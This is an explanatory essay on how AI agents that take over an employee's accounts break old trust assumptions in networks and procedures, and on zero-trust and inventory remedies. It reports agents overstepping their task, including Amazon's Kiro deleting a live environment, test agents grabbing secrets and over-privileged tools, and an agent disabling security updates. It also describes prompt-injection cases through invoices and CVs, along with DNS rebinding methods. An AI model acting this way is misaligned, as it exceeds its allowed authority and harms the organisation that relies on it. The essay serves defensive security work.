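# Putting an AI agent in a person's place: the trust assumptions in networks, services and workflows that fail, and how far zero trust repairs them

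## What it means for an agent to take over a person's position

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Organisations now use such agents in place of people. The agent takes over the person's position, which consists of their accounts, credentials, open sessions, access to the company network and standing in office procedures. Networks, services and procedures trust a position partly because of their designers' unstated beliefs about who or what occupies it, called trust assumptions. Many of these date from a time when the occupant could only be a person or a program with fixed behaviour.

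A clerk who pays a company's suppliers signs in to a company laptop in the morning, opens the mail, the accounting system and a shared drive, and leaves them open. The clerk then starts an agent on the laptop, asks it to match the week's invoices against purchase orders and queue the payments, and goes to lunch. The agent works through the clerk's browser. For each payment, the accounting system receives a request from a registered company laptop, at an address on the office network, in a session the clerk started with a password and a code from the clerk's phone. Nothing in the request shows that the clerk is away. Nobody broke in, the clerk was authorized to make these payments by hand, and the log will show the clerk's name beside each one.

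Public figures on how often this happens come mostly from companies that sell security products. *Misplaced Trust*, a survey of 3,000 workers and 800 IT and security leaders in the United States, Britain and France by Dashlane, which sells a password manager, reports that employees are giving agents access to work accounts and that many IT teams do not know it. Arkose Labs, which sells defences against bots, studied agents that reach businesses from outside. It judged most of the agent sessions to be legitimate, but in 97.7% of those the business had no verified statement of the agent's identity or of the person behind it, according to Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* That figure does not cover internal systems, but it suggests that agents rarely identify themselves, even to businesses that want to know who they are.

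People lend out their logins because the proper route is slow. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops identity standards, gives the example of Bob, who can read a file of Alice's and wants Carol to read it too. Only Alice can add Carol to the list of permitted readers. If Alice is away, Bob can wait, but he is more likely to give Carol his own login, as the clerk did with the agent.

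### Authority that nobody selects

A request normally has to pass two checks. Authentication establishes who or what is making the request, for instance by a password or a certificate stored on the laptop. Authorization determines whether that requester may have what it requests. The clerk's agent passes both. Authentication happened once, in the morning, and established that the clerk was there. Authorization happens at each payment and checks whether the clerk's account may make it.

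Security engineers limit the harm that any one actor can do by applying the principle of least privilege. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003), a paper on access control, describes this as every entity operating with "the minimal set of privileges necessary to complete its task". Matching invoices requires only one mail folder, the purchase orders, and the right to queue payments to suppliers already on file. An agent that takes over the clerk's position gets all of the clerk's access, including years of correspondence and every folder that colleagues ever shared.

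The agent also gets these permissions in a form that is easy to use by accident. Miller and colleagues define ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world without keys, where a door opens by itself if the person walking up to it is worthy. Files on a Unix computer work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. An open browser session works in much the same way, since the browser automatically attaches proof of the login to each request.

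*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) applied the term to agents that run on cloud machines and pick up whatever passwords, network access and operating-system privileges the machine holds. None of the failures Goel describes requires a software flaw. In a small experiment, Goel gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, since superseded, five tools: reading files, writing files, running system commands, sending web requests and starting an automated software pipeline. Goel ran four scenarios ten times each without protections and counted the runs in which the agent went beyond its task. When secrets were left in the machine's settings, the agent reached them in all ten runs. In another scenario, the agent used the command tool in four of the ten runs, although the less powerful tools for reading and writing files would have sufficed.

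Ten runs of a scenario designed to bring out a failure are weak evidence of how often that failure happens in an office. The 40% still matters because the scenario needed no attacker. Simple protections, such as removing secrets from the environment beforehand, substantially reduced the unsafe runs.

### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the standard account of ambient authority going wrong. It is what he calls a nearly true story, set in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

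Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, in a directory named SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had also made the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a separate file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler what Hardy calls "home files license", permission to write files in its own home directory.

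Tymshare's billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to put debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and the company lost them.

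The user was allowed to run the compiler and name an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX, so no check failed. The user was not allowed to overwrite the billing file, but the operating system checked only the authority of the program making the request. The write was therefore allowed on the compiler's authority, though its purpose was entirely the user's.

Hardy then looks for the line of code to blame and cannot find one. A rule against output files in other directories would have blocked people who had good reasons to send output there. A rule against SYSX in particular was not possible when the programmers wrote the code, because the name did not exist yet, and someone with proper access might well want output there. A rule against the billing file by name would have left SYSX's other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have had to amend the compiler whenever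 a new one appeared. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong only later, when somebody else gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated and sensible purpose. Similarly, when someone adds an agent to a working office, the change that breaks an old procedure may be nowhere near that procedure.

He traces the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the licence. The compiler could not indicate which authority it was using for a given write. That makes it a deputy, which Miller and colleagues define as a program that must manage authorities from several sources. A confused deputy is one that somebody has manipulated into using its authority wrongly.

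Tymshare first tried to patch the problem with a new system call that let a program "switch hats" to state whose authority it was using. Under the user's authority, the request for the billing file would have failed, as it should. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and permissions governed more than files. The rules for opening a file were already growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down they took fourteen logical operators.

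Hardy came to favour the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for the output file, but a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to hand over, even if they knew the file's name. Hardy and his colleagues found that their capability systems were usually smaller than equivalents that relied on access lists, because the tokens replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms. They had feared that the tokens would take up too much storage.

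### Instructions and data in the same text

Hardy's user influenced the compiler through a single file name. An agent takes in whole documents, so the comparison with the compiler starts to weaken here.

Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in the material it reads as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), by David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022 and gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. Without any access to the recruiter's system, a candidate can hide an instruction in a CV to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction.

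This often reminds web developers of SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form on a web page. Developers can prevent that attack by sending the database its command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database engine never executes the input. David C argues that language models allow no such cure, because a model receives commands and data as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Filters that look for injected text, training that favours the developer's instructions, and markers around untrusted passages all make the attack harder, but in his view they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none.

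Suppose one of the clerk's invoices contains an instruction from the supplier to any software that reads it. The model receives this instruction together with the clerk's request. If the model follows the supplier's instruction, the resulting payment goes out in the clerk's session, and the accounting system accepts it because the clerk has the authority to make it. As with the billing file, someone without authority has used a program that has it, without failing any check.

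These cures are harder to apply to an agent. The compiler wrote statistics at one point in its code and debugging output at another, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. An agent has no such fixed points, because the model works out what it is doing, and for whom, from the text it is given, and the injected line corrupts that process. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and recommends that designers restrict what the system can do by ordinary, non-AI means instead of trying to keep every hostile text away from it. He passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This resembles Tymshare's hat-switching, except that the surrounding system makes the switch. Applied strictly, the rule would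 stop the clerk's agent from queuing a payment while it was processing a supplier's invoice, which is most of what the clerk wanted it to do.

How often prompt injection succeeds varies with the model and the defences, but the rate could fall a long way without removing the need to design for failure. A position that can move money has to be safe even when the model gets it wrong. David C writes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

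### Six assumptions about who is acting

Vulnerability to prompt injection is only one way an agent differs from the clerk. The people who designed the accounting system, the network and the payment procedure had a clerk in mind, and they made at least six assumptions that can fail when an agent takes the clerk's place.

1. The request comes from inside, so the service can trust it. Many internal services check little or nothing beyond the network address. The agent is inside from its first minute, and it brings in text from outside with every message and web page it opens. DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat a private service as part of an outside site, broke this assumption on the web well before agents existed.

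2. The session is the user's, so the user meant it. A login shows that the clerk was at the keyboard at some point. Cross-site request forgery, in which one website causes a visitor's browser to send another site a request carrying the visitor's session, showed long ago that a valid session and a deliberate act can come apart. With an agent they come apart in normal use, all day.

3. The program is a known one, so its behaviour is known. A spreadsheet runs the same code on Monday and on Tuesday. An administrator who approves an agent has approved software whose conduct also depends on what it happens to read and on how it interprets its goal. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives the example of an agent with orders to maximise a system's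 uptime that switches off security updates because they force restarts.

4. A person is present and using judgment. Plenty of procedures are loose on paper and safe in practice because somebody would notice. The same agencies imagine a company insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and, while it is at it, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, since its permissions cover both, although the insider has no authority over those logs. A technician would probably have asked why.

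5. Actions come at human pace. A clerk can open only so many invoices in a morning, and that limit caps the damage between the first mistake and the moment a colleague spots it. Few people ever wrote this limit into a policy, because nobody had to. An agent can work through the whole archive in the same morning, and anyone who wants the old cap back has to build it.

6. The named account holder is responsible. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, mail and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through the agent alters contracts and approves payments. The audit log records a trusted identity doing permitted things, which delays discovery. Arkose Labs asked 300 enterprise leaders in February 2026 whether they could prove that an agent had caused an incident, and only 26% were very confident that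 they could, as Stojan reports.

Trust in network location and in open sessions was already unsound when people sat at every keyboard, and engineers have had decades to work out repairs. The assumptions about judgment, pace and responsibility held up tolerably well because a human being came with the account, and most systems have no control that would take over if that person left. More generally, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that governance designed for human actors does "not always translate effectively" to agents.

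### From the perimeter to zero trust

Companies long defended their networks at the edge. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) compares this arrangement to a medieval castle, where anyone who gets past the drawbridge has ready access to whatever is inside. In 2004 a group called the Jericho Forum publicised the case against trust based on network location. The name "zero trust" came from John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester. His report *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) told security staff to "stop trusting packets as if they were people", because packets, the units in which data crosses a network, don't reveal their sender's intentions. Its main example was Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a firm that supplied software to credit bureaus, who set up a laptop so that accomplices could download credit reports automatically. The laptop kept working for two years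 after he left the job. Kindervag proposed securing every access regardless of where it comes from, granting the least privilege and enforcing it strictly, and inspecting and logging all traffic.

Google began building a large working version of zero trust after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009, according to Ward and Beyer's *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. The paper describes how Google put its internal applications on the public internet behind a gateway and made access depend on the device and the user, whether the user was in the office or a coffee shop. In 2020 the US standards agency NIST published *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues), which became a common reference. It describes a policy decision point, which decides whether a request may go ahead, and a policy enforcement point, which carries out that decision. It compares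 the trusted zone to an airport departure hall, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted and can move about freely. Zero trust makes this zone as small as possible by moving the checkpoint close to each resource.

This addresses the assumption about network location but does much less about the clerk's agent. In Ward and Beyer's example of a Google application, the gateway confirms on every request that the user belongs to the right group, that the device is managed and in good standing, and that both have a sufficient level of trust. An agent running on an employee's managed laptop, inside the employee's login, would meet all of those conditions. Rose and colleagues concede a similar point, that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account can reach, though unusual access patterns may reveal the attacker.

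A short passage on software agents that help run a network's security already warns that an attacker might trick such an agent into doing what the attacker could not. It adds that agents may have to meet a lower standard of authentication than people do, such as a simple key instead of a password and a second factor. The clerk's agent faces no authentication check of its own, because it started work after the clerk had passed the only one.

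## Listing what the agent inherits

Before an organisation can limit what an agent may do, someone has to list what the agent would otherwise receive. A person's position rarely comes with such a list. Administrators know which accounts they created, and the person knows which systems they open most days, but their combined knowledge still leaves out a good deal. An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows how far actual permissions can differ from what people assume.

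### The AWS outage of December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption to a system used by AWS customers after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes in mid-December. Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's account of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. The Financial Times also described a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

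Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the interruption had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions. It also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role (a named set of permissions) "with broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default asks for authorization before it acts. That leaves open whether this engineer had changed the setting or approved the deletion. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in the company.

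In both accounts, an AWS service went down in December, an AI tool was involved (by coincidence, in Amazon's view), and the access controls allowed a change they should have stopped. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers depend on. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

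Amazon is right that the role was too broad before Kiro used it, and that an engineer could have deleted the environment by hand. But an engineer can hold excess permissions for years without using them or even knowing about them, while an agent looking for a way to finish its task may well try them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which six models chose a more privileged tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Somebody at AWS expected the role to be narrower than it was, and an inventory made before Kiro ran would have let them compare that expectation with the role's actual permissions.

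### What goes on the list

Each line of the inventory records one thing the position lets someone reach or do, who granted it, whether the agent's task needs it, and which assumption about the occupant made granting it seem safe. The company's account directory supplies only part of this, and the rest comes from examining the machine and asking the person and their colleagues.

The list can start with credentials, such as saved passwords, access keys in files and certificates on the laptop. Logs attribute each use of a credential to the person it names, on the assumption that this person is responsible for it. Open sessions need separate entries, because a browser may still be signed in to services whose passwords the clerk has long forgotten. Those services treat every request as one the user intended.

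The agent inherits the laptop's network reach, which covers every internal service the laptop can contact. Some of these services require no login and accept requests because they come from inside the network, so no list of accounts will include them.

The inventory should record the files the account can open, which are usually far more than the person opens. Companies tolerate loosely shared folders because they assume readers use judgment and work at human pace. For example, ten years of contracts in a folder open to the whole department are fairly safe as long as nobody has time to read them.

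Tools include ordinary programs, the command line, scheduled jobs and any connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for linking agents to tools and data through small servers. Whoever approved these tools assumed a known program with known behaviour. The inventory also has to include whatever each tool can start. Goel describes an agent that runs in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access, but can trigger the company's automated software pipeline. The pipeline runs with production credentials, so the agent can use it to do things that its own permissions rule out. Goel also lists the agent's ability to make changes that outlast the task, such as editing a configuration file or creating an account.

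Goel also repeated the experiment with protections in place, and the results give some reason to put effort into this list. Three protections limited what the agent could do: a short list of permitted tools, the removal of secrets from the machine's settings, and a policy check on pipeline scripts. Goel saw no unsafe behaviour in the runs with these three. The fourth filtered hostile instructions out of the text the agent read, and it only cut unsafe runs from nine in ten to five in ten. The difference fits David C's advice to restrict what the system can do.

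The last two items exist mostly in people's heads. One is the person's standing in procedures. The bank may accept the clerk's word on the phone, the warehouse may release a held delivery when the clerk emails, and the IT help desk may reset a password for a familiar name. No system stores these permissions, so the only way to find them is to ask people. They all depend on a person being present and using judgment, and many also depend on requests arriving a few at a time.

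The agent also inherits the trust that colleagues and other programs place in the position's output. A manager who approves the clerk's weekly payment list may have stopped reading it closely, assuming that a careful person had already checked it. Amazon described a real case of such trust in a March 2026 statement about outages on its retail site. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again put the blame elsewhere, on systems that let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

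Software can extend the same trust. In the purchasing scenario that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published in May 2026, the company avoids friction by reviewing the agent's permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust its actions. The attacker who takes over the purchasing agent can therefore also mislead every agent that depends on it. A list made at deployment would have missed this trust because it did not exist yet. The line for output therefore needs regular review even when no permissions have changed.

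### The clerk's position, counted

The following illustrative figures are for the accounts clerk whose agent matches invoices against purchase orders and queues payments. Each kind of action that the clerk's account allows in a system counts as one right.

| System | What the clerk's account can do | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read, send, delete, set forwarding rules (4) | Read (1) |
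| Accounting system | Read purchase orders, read the ledger, enter invoices, queue payments, add suppliers, change suppliers' bank details (6) | Read purchase orders, queue payments (2) |
| Shared drive | Read, write, delete, share with others (4) | None |
| Bank's website | View balances, download statements (2) | None |
| Suppliers' websites | Download invoices, change the company's contact details (2) | None |
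| Staff chat | Read, post (2) | None |
| Personnel system | View payslips, file expenses, change the clerk's own bank details (3) | None |
| Total | 23 rights in 7 systems | 3 rights in 2 systems |

An agent that took over the position would inherit 20 rights it has no use for and access to five systems it never needs to open. Even the three useful rights are too broad. The right to read mail covers every folder, although the invoices are all in one, and the right to queue payments may have no upper limit.

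A plain count of rights also treats them all alike, though viewing a balance is much less dangerous than changing a supplier's bank details. Some rights are more dangerous in combination. An account that can both change a supplier's bank details and queue a payment to that supplier can send the company's money anywhere. The clerk has had both rights for years without incident, but the clerk's record is no evidence that an agent would use them safely.

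Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, compared the permissions agents are given with those their tasks require. The study used 600 office tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the fewest permissions it required out of a possible 15, and the permissions were weighted from one to three by risk. Compared with granting everything, limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding a model that predicted the necessary permissions from each task's description raised this to 84.4%. The second figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because the model also withheld at least one permission that the task needed in about a fifth of the test cases. Even so, the large difference between the two figures suggests that much of the surplus lies within the role itself.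 An inventory that lists only "standard access for accounts clerks" would therefore miss most of the surplus.

According to Noyan, companies gave each role every permission it might ever need because nobody could adjust a person's access for each task. People mostly left the extra permissions unused. The remedy for an agent is its own account with narrower permissions. This step comes after the inventory, whose column of what the task needs is a first draft of those permissions.

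### Agents that nobody registered

Listing what comes with a position helps only if someone knows that an agent is about to take it over. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Of the respondents, 68% said they were highly confident that they could see their organisation's agents, yet 82% had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year, and 41% said this had happened more than once.

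Two other surveys asked whether organisations keep a list of their agents. In autumn 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 285 professionals for Strata Identity, which sells identity management. Only 21% said their organisation kept a real-time register of agents. A further 32% had records that were not real-time, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's breakdown of the answers. In August 2026 the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates published a survey of 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, 53% reported an automated central inventory, 18% a manual one and about 28% only partial visibility.

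The increase from 21% to 53% might reflect progress, but the surveys had different questions and respondents, and all the sponsors profit from alarm. According to the summary of the Cequence survey, 47% also cannot reliably list their agents, but this figure appears to count every manual inventory as unreliable. The 82% is harder to dismiss than the other figures because it is based on what respondents had found, not on how well they thought they were doing. It could even be too low, since an organisation that never looks for unknown agents won't find any.

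*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains why agents are technically difficult to find. Company inventories record installed products, but an agent can be a script of a few dozen lines that has no installer and runs with its user's rights. From the network, an administrator sees an encrypted connection to an outside service, or nothing if the model runs on the laptop. Behaviour is not conclusive either, because a program that installs software packages also keeps a connection open and runs commands. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has such a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service that is not an AI model.

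Their own detector, for Windows computers, therefore checks which service a program contacts, together with configuration files, installed software and the record of past programs. They tested it five times on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads. Two simple rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin as an agent, while the detector flagged none and found each agent in most of the runs. But it caught an occasionally active agent in only about one scan out of three, and it missed very short-lived agents altogether.

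For an inventory, the configuration files may be the most useful of these traces. Many agents list their MCP servers in a file in the user's profile, which is there even when the agent isn't running. Agents also leave behind scripts, scheduled jobs and new MCP servers that nobody approved, and some of these start agents of their own. Canale and Soulis give a simple model in which this unapproved software grows exponentially once agents create it faster than the organisation retires it. They present this as an argument, not a measurement, but it means that an inventory of a working agent has to include what the agent has built.

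The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted register of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that is not on it. Refusing access works well for agents that present their own credentials, but it does not stop the agent in the clerk's browser, which presents the clerk's. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey of 228 professionals financed by Aembit, another identity company, suggests that this arrangement is common. In it, 31% said their organisations let agents operate under human users' identities, and 68% could not clearly tell the actions of agents from those of people.

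### Permissions that pile up

Even a complete inventory goes out of date, nearly always because access has grown. People change jobs and keep access to their old folders, and a colleague on leave lends a permission that nobody revokes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis, which found that accounts across several cloud providers used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, which classified 99.8% of them as over-privileged. According to the paper, excess permissions last because their holders seldom use them, so nothing breaks and nobody complains.

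Agents accumulate permissions in the same way, and faster when the people who install them want to avoid interruptions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Confidence is also a poor guide to whether agents' access is properly limited. In the Cequence survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave their agents least privilege (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*).

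An agent can also keep its access after its work ends. Organisations in the same survey had paused or ended about 30% of their agent pilots, and many had not cleaned up afterwards, although the pilots had received credentials and access to production. Only 21% of respondents to the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents. An abandoned pilot is in some ways worse than an active one, because its credentials still work and nobody is monitoring their use.

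Each line of the inventory therefore needs an owner and an expiry date as well as a description. The owner should review the line when the agent gets a new task or tool, when the person it stands in for changes jobs, and when the work ends. At that last review, the owner must revoke the credentials, close the sessions and remove any scripts and scheduled jobs the agent has left running.

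## Checking services that trust a network location

The clerk's laptop can reach several services that require no password. The office printer accepts jobs from any computer in the building. A colleague has allowed anonymous access to a shared folder because only other staff can connect to it, and an internal web server provides confidential documents without a password for the same reason. *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (Jackson, Barth and colleagues, 2009) describes arrangements like these on internal networks. It adds that administrators often patch internal machines later than internet-facing ones, because patching is slow and can have unpredictable effects.

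Other services run on the laptop itself. Programs on the same computer often communicate through the loopback address (localhost), which a computer uses to reach its own services. Other computers cannot connect to a service that listens only on that address, so developers tend to treat every caller as a program the user chose to run. A login would be a nuisance and would seem to add no safety.

An agent in the clerk's position can connect to all of these, so someone has to go through the network reach recorded in the inventory and identify which services rely on the caller's location. Web developers have dealt with this assumption for three decades, and most of the available repairs come from their work.

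### Trusted hosts and firewalls

Bellovin criticised this practice in 1989 in *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite*, when some computers on the early internet identified a caller by its network address. His main example was the r-utilities, a set of Berkeley Unix programs, one of which let a user on a trusted machine run commands on another. Robert Morris had already found a way for an outsider to pass as a trusted machine, and Kevin Mitnick later used the idea against the researcher Tsutomu Shimomura.

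Bellovin reprinted the paper some fifteen years later with a commentary, *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*, which explains how he came to worry about addresses. Someone at Bell Labs had plugged a new workstation into the site's main network instead of a department's. Its software found no server to assign it an address, so it took the address of the gateway router, the machine that passed traffic between networks. This was an accident, but Bellovin concluded that anyone could do it on purpose. He also argues more generally that engineers go wrong when they rely on a lower layer of a system for guarantees it never provided. A network address is meant to get replies to the right machine, and its designers never promised that it would identify anyone.

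In 1989 he considered having the gateway reject packets from outside that carried an inside address as a defence. He notes in the commentary that this is now called a firewall. Firewalls made inside addresses look trustworthy again. If a request to the printer carried the address of the clerk's laptop, it really had come from the laptop. But the address did not show who had written the software that sent the request, and before long much of that software came from strangers.

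### The page's author was outside

A web browser downloads programs from the sites its user visits and runs them on the user's computer. To keep these programs apart, browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one site from reading another site's data. The policy identifies a site by the first part of its web address, chiefly its name. But the browser connects to a numeric address, which it looks up in the Domain Name System (DNS), and the owner of a name decides which numeric address the DNS returns.

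DNS rebinding exploits this gap. The owner of an outside site changes the address behind the site's name to that of a private service on the visitor's network. The name stays the same, so the browser treats the private service as part of the outside site and lets the site's page read from it. The request reaches the private service from an employee's computer inside the firewall, but an outsider wrote the page that sent it.

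This attack works without breaking into the DNS. Jackson and colleagues point out that DNSSEC, which protects DNS records with digital signatures, does not help, because the attacker owns the name and can sign its records legitimately. The browser is a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler. It gets its place on the network from the employee and its instructions from the page, but the printer or web server at the other end sees only its place on the network.

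*Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) describes an early form of the problem in applets, small Java programs that web pages could run in a visitor's browser. An applet was supposed to connect only to the server it had come from. To enforce this, the browser looked up the addresses of that server and of the machine the applet asked to reach, and allowed the connection if the two lists had any address in common. But an attacker who wrote the applet could choose the second name and run the DNS server that answered for it, and so supply the evidence for the access decision. Dean and colleagues considered this particularly dangerous behind a firewall, where one applet could attack any machine on the internal network.

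Sun, which developed Java, and Netscape, which made the leading browser, issued patches, but another flaw described in the same paper made the attack possible again. Later versions of Java compared numeric addresses and let each applet connect only to the address it had come from. That stopped this attack, but browsers still identified sites by name.

### The 2007 advertisement

Jackson and colleagues at Stanford University measured how many browsers an outsider could use in this way. For three nights in late April 2007, they ran an advertisement through an ordinary advertising network, bidding 50 cents per thousand views and spending $10 a day. The advertisement used Flash, a widely installed browser add-on, to try to fetch a document from a second machine in their laboratory, which the browser's rules should have prevented. It succeeded in 30,636 of 50,951 views (60.1%), without anyone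 having to click. The connection lasted as long as the advertisement stayed open. The median view lasted 32 seconds, but a quarter lasted more than four minutes. They estimated that an attacker could use 100,000 network addresses for under $100.

Because the target belonged to the researchers, the experiment counted browsers whose network location an attacker could use, but not the internal services that would have answered without a login. The success rate also depended on a flaw in Flash that Adobe fixed by adopting the researchers' proposals. The price is the more lasting result, because it shows that an attacker did not have to pick a company and lure its staff to a website. Jackson and colleagues also note that the logs of any machine attacked this way would show the attack coming from the user whose connection the attacker had used.

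Browsers already had a defence called pinning, which meant they kept using the first numeric address they received for a name. But add-ons such as Java looked names up for themselves, so the browser and the add-on could hold different addresses for the same name. Pinning also broke legitimate sites. The team checked 336 names that supplied content to the 100 most visited English-language websites, and 42% of them gave more than one address within a day. Sites do this partly so that visitors can switch to another server when one fails, but a strictly pinned browser could have used only about 16% of those addresses on average.

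The team therefore recommended two repairs outside the browser. The first was a filter on the company's DNS server that rejects any answer mapping an external name to an internal address. Their version, dnswall, took about 300 lines of code. The hard part is listing every internal address, because a computer may answer to a whole block of loopback addresses and to addresses in several newer formats.

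The second repair is a check in the service itself. Every web request carries a Host header, which gives the name of the site the browser is trying to contact, and a page's script cannot change it. During DNS rebinding, the header contains the outside site's name even though the request reaches the internal service. A service with a fixed name can refuse any request whose Host header doesn't match it. Many home routers have no fixed name, so the researchers thought the DNS filter suited them better.

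### Home devices in 2018

Both repairs took little effort, and several open-source firewall projects adopted the filter. Eleven years after the Stanford experiment, Acar, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Web-based Attacks to Discover and Control Local IoT Devices*, looked at whether the repairs had reached ordinary homes. They connected 15 household devices to a test network and found that seven ran a local web service. They tried DNS rebinding on six of these, including a Google Home speaker, a Samsung television and a D-Link camera. They could read information from all six and send commands to four, for instance to restart the speaker or play a video on the television.

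None of the six devices checked the Host header, and none of the eight internet and DNS providers in the study filtered internal addresses out of its DNS answers. Fifteen devices donated by one industry laboratory cannot represent the whole market, but they included products from some of the largest manufacturers, whose engineers almost certainly had the skill to add the check.

The manufacturers left out a login because it would have complicated every connection from other software. *Fast Web-based Attacks to Discover and Control IoT Devices*, a companion article from the same team, explains that phone apps, hubs and home-automation software needed to find and control the devices. Agent developers later faced the same choice with local tools and often left out a login too.

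As a partial defence, two Google products refused commands from any program that identified itself as a browser. This worked in Chrome and Safari but failed in Firefox, which let a page's script change the header that identifies the browser. Acar and colleagues recommend checking headers that scripts cannot alter, such as Host and Origin. The Origin header names the site whose page caused the request. These checks depend on headers that browsers fill in truthfully, but a program that is not a browser can put anything in them.

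### Permission prompts in browsers

In 2018, Acar and colleagues called a browser-based defence an open research problem because earlier attempts had broken some websites and created new security holes. Version 94 of Google's Chrome browser stopped public sites loaded without encryption from contacting private networks. Chrome for Developers' *The Private Network Access (PNA) for non-secure contexts deprecation trial is ending* describes that block as one step in a gradual rollout.

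Chrome 142 went further by requiring the user's permission for local access. According to Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment*, a notice from the project that develops Chrome's underlying code, the rule covers any request from a public website to a local or loopback address. It also covers requests from an internal website to loopback, so a page on the company intranet needs permission to reach programs on the clerk's laptop. Microsoft's Edge adopted the same prompt in version 143, according to Esri's *What to know about new permission prompt for Google Chrome 142* (2025). Esri, which makes mapping software, was warning customers that the prompt would affect web maps that fetch data from internal servers.

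This is the first of these defences that protects a service whose owner has done nothing, but it works by asking the person at the browser, who may not understand the question. The University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission* gives the wording as "Look for and connect to any device on your local network". Someone who reads that will probably think of printers, and few will realise that the site may also be able to reach an agent on their own laptop. According to *Local network access*, in MDN's reference for web developers, browser makers have since split the permission in two, one for the local network and one for loopback, so a site can have access to the printer without access to programs on the laptop.

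The prompt is also designed for a person to answer. If the clerk's agent is operating the browser, the agent may answer it instead, possibly following advice on the page requesting access. An organisation that lets agents use browsers should set these permissions in advance and not leave the choice to the agent.

### Agent tools with the same default

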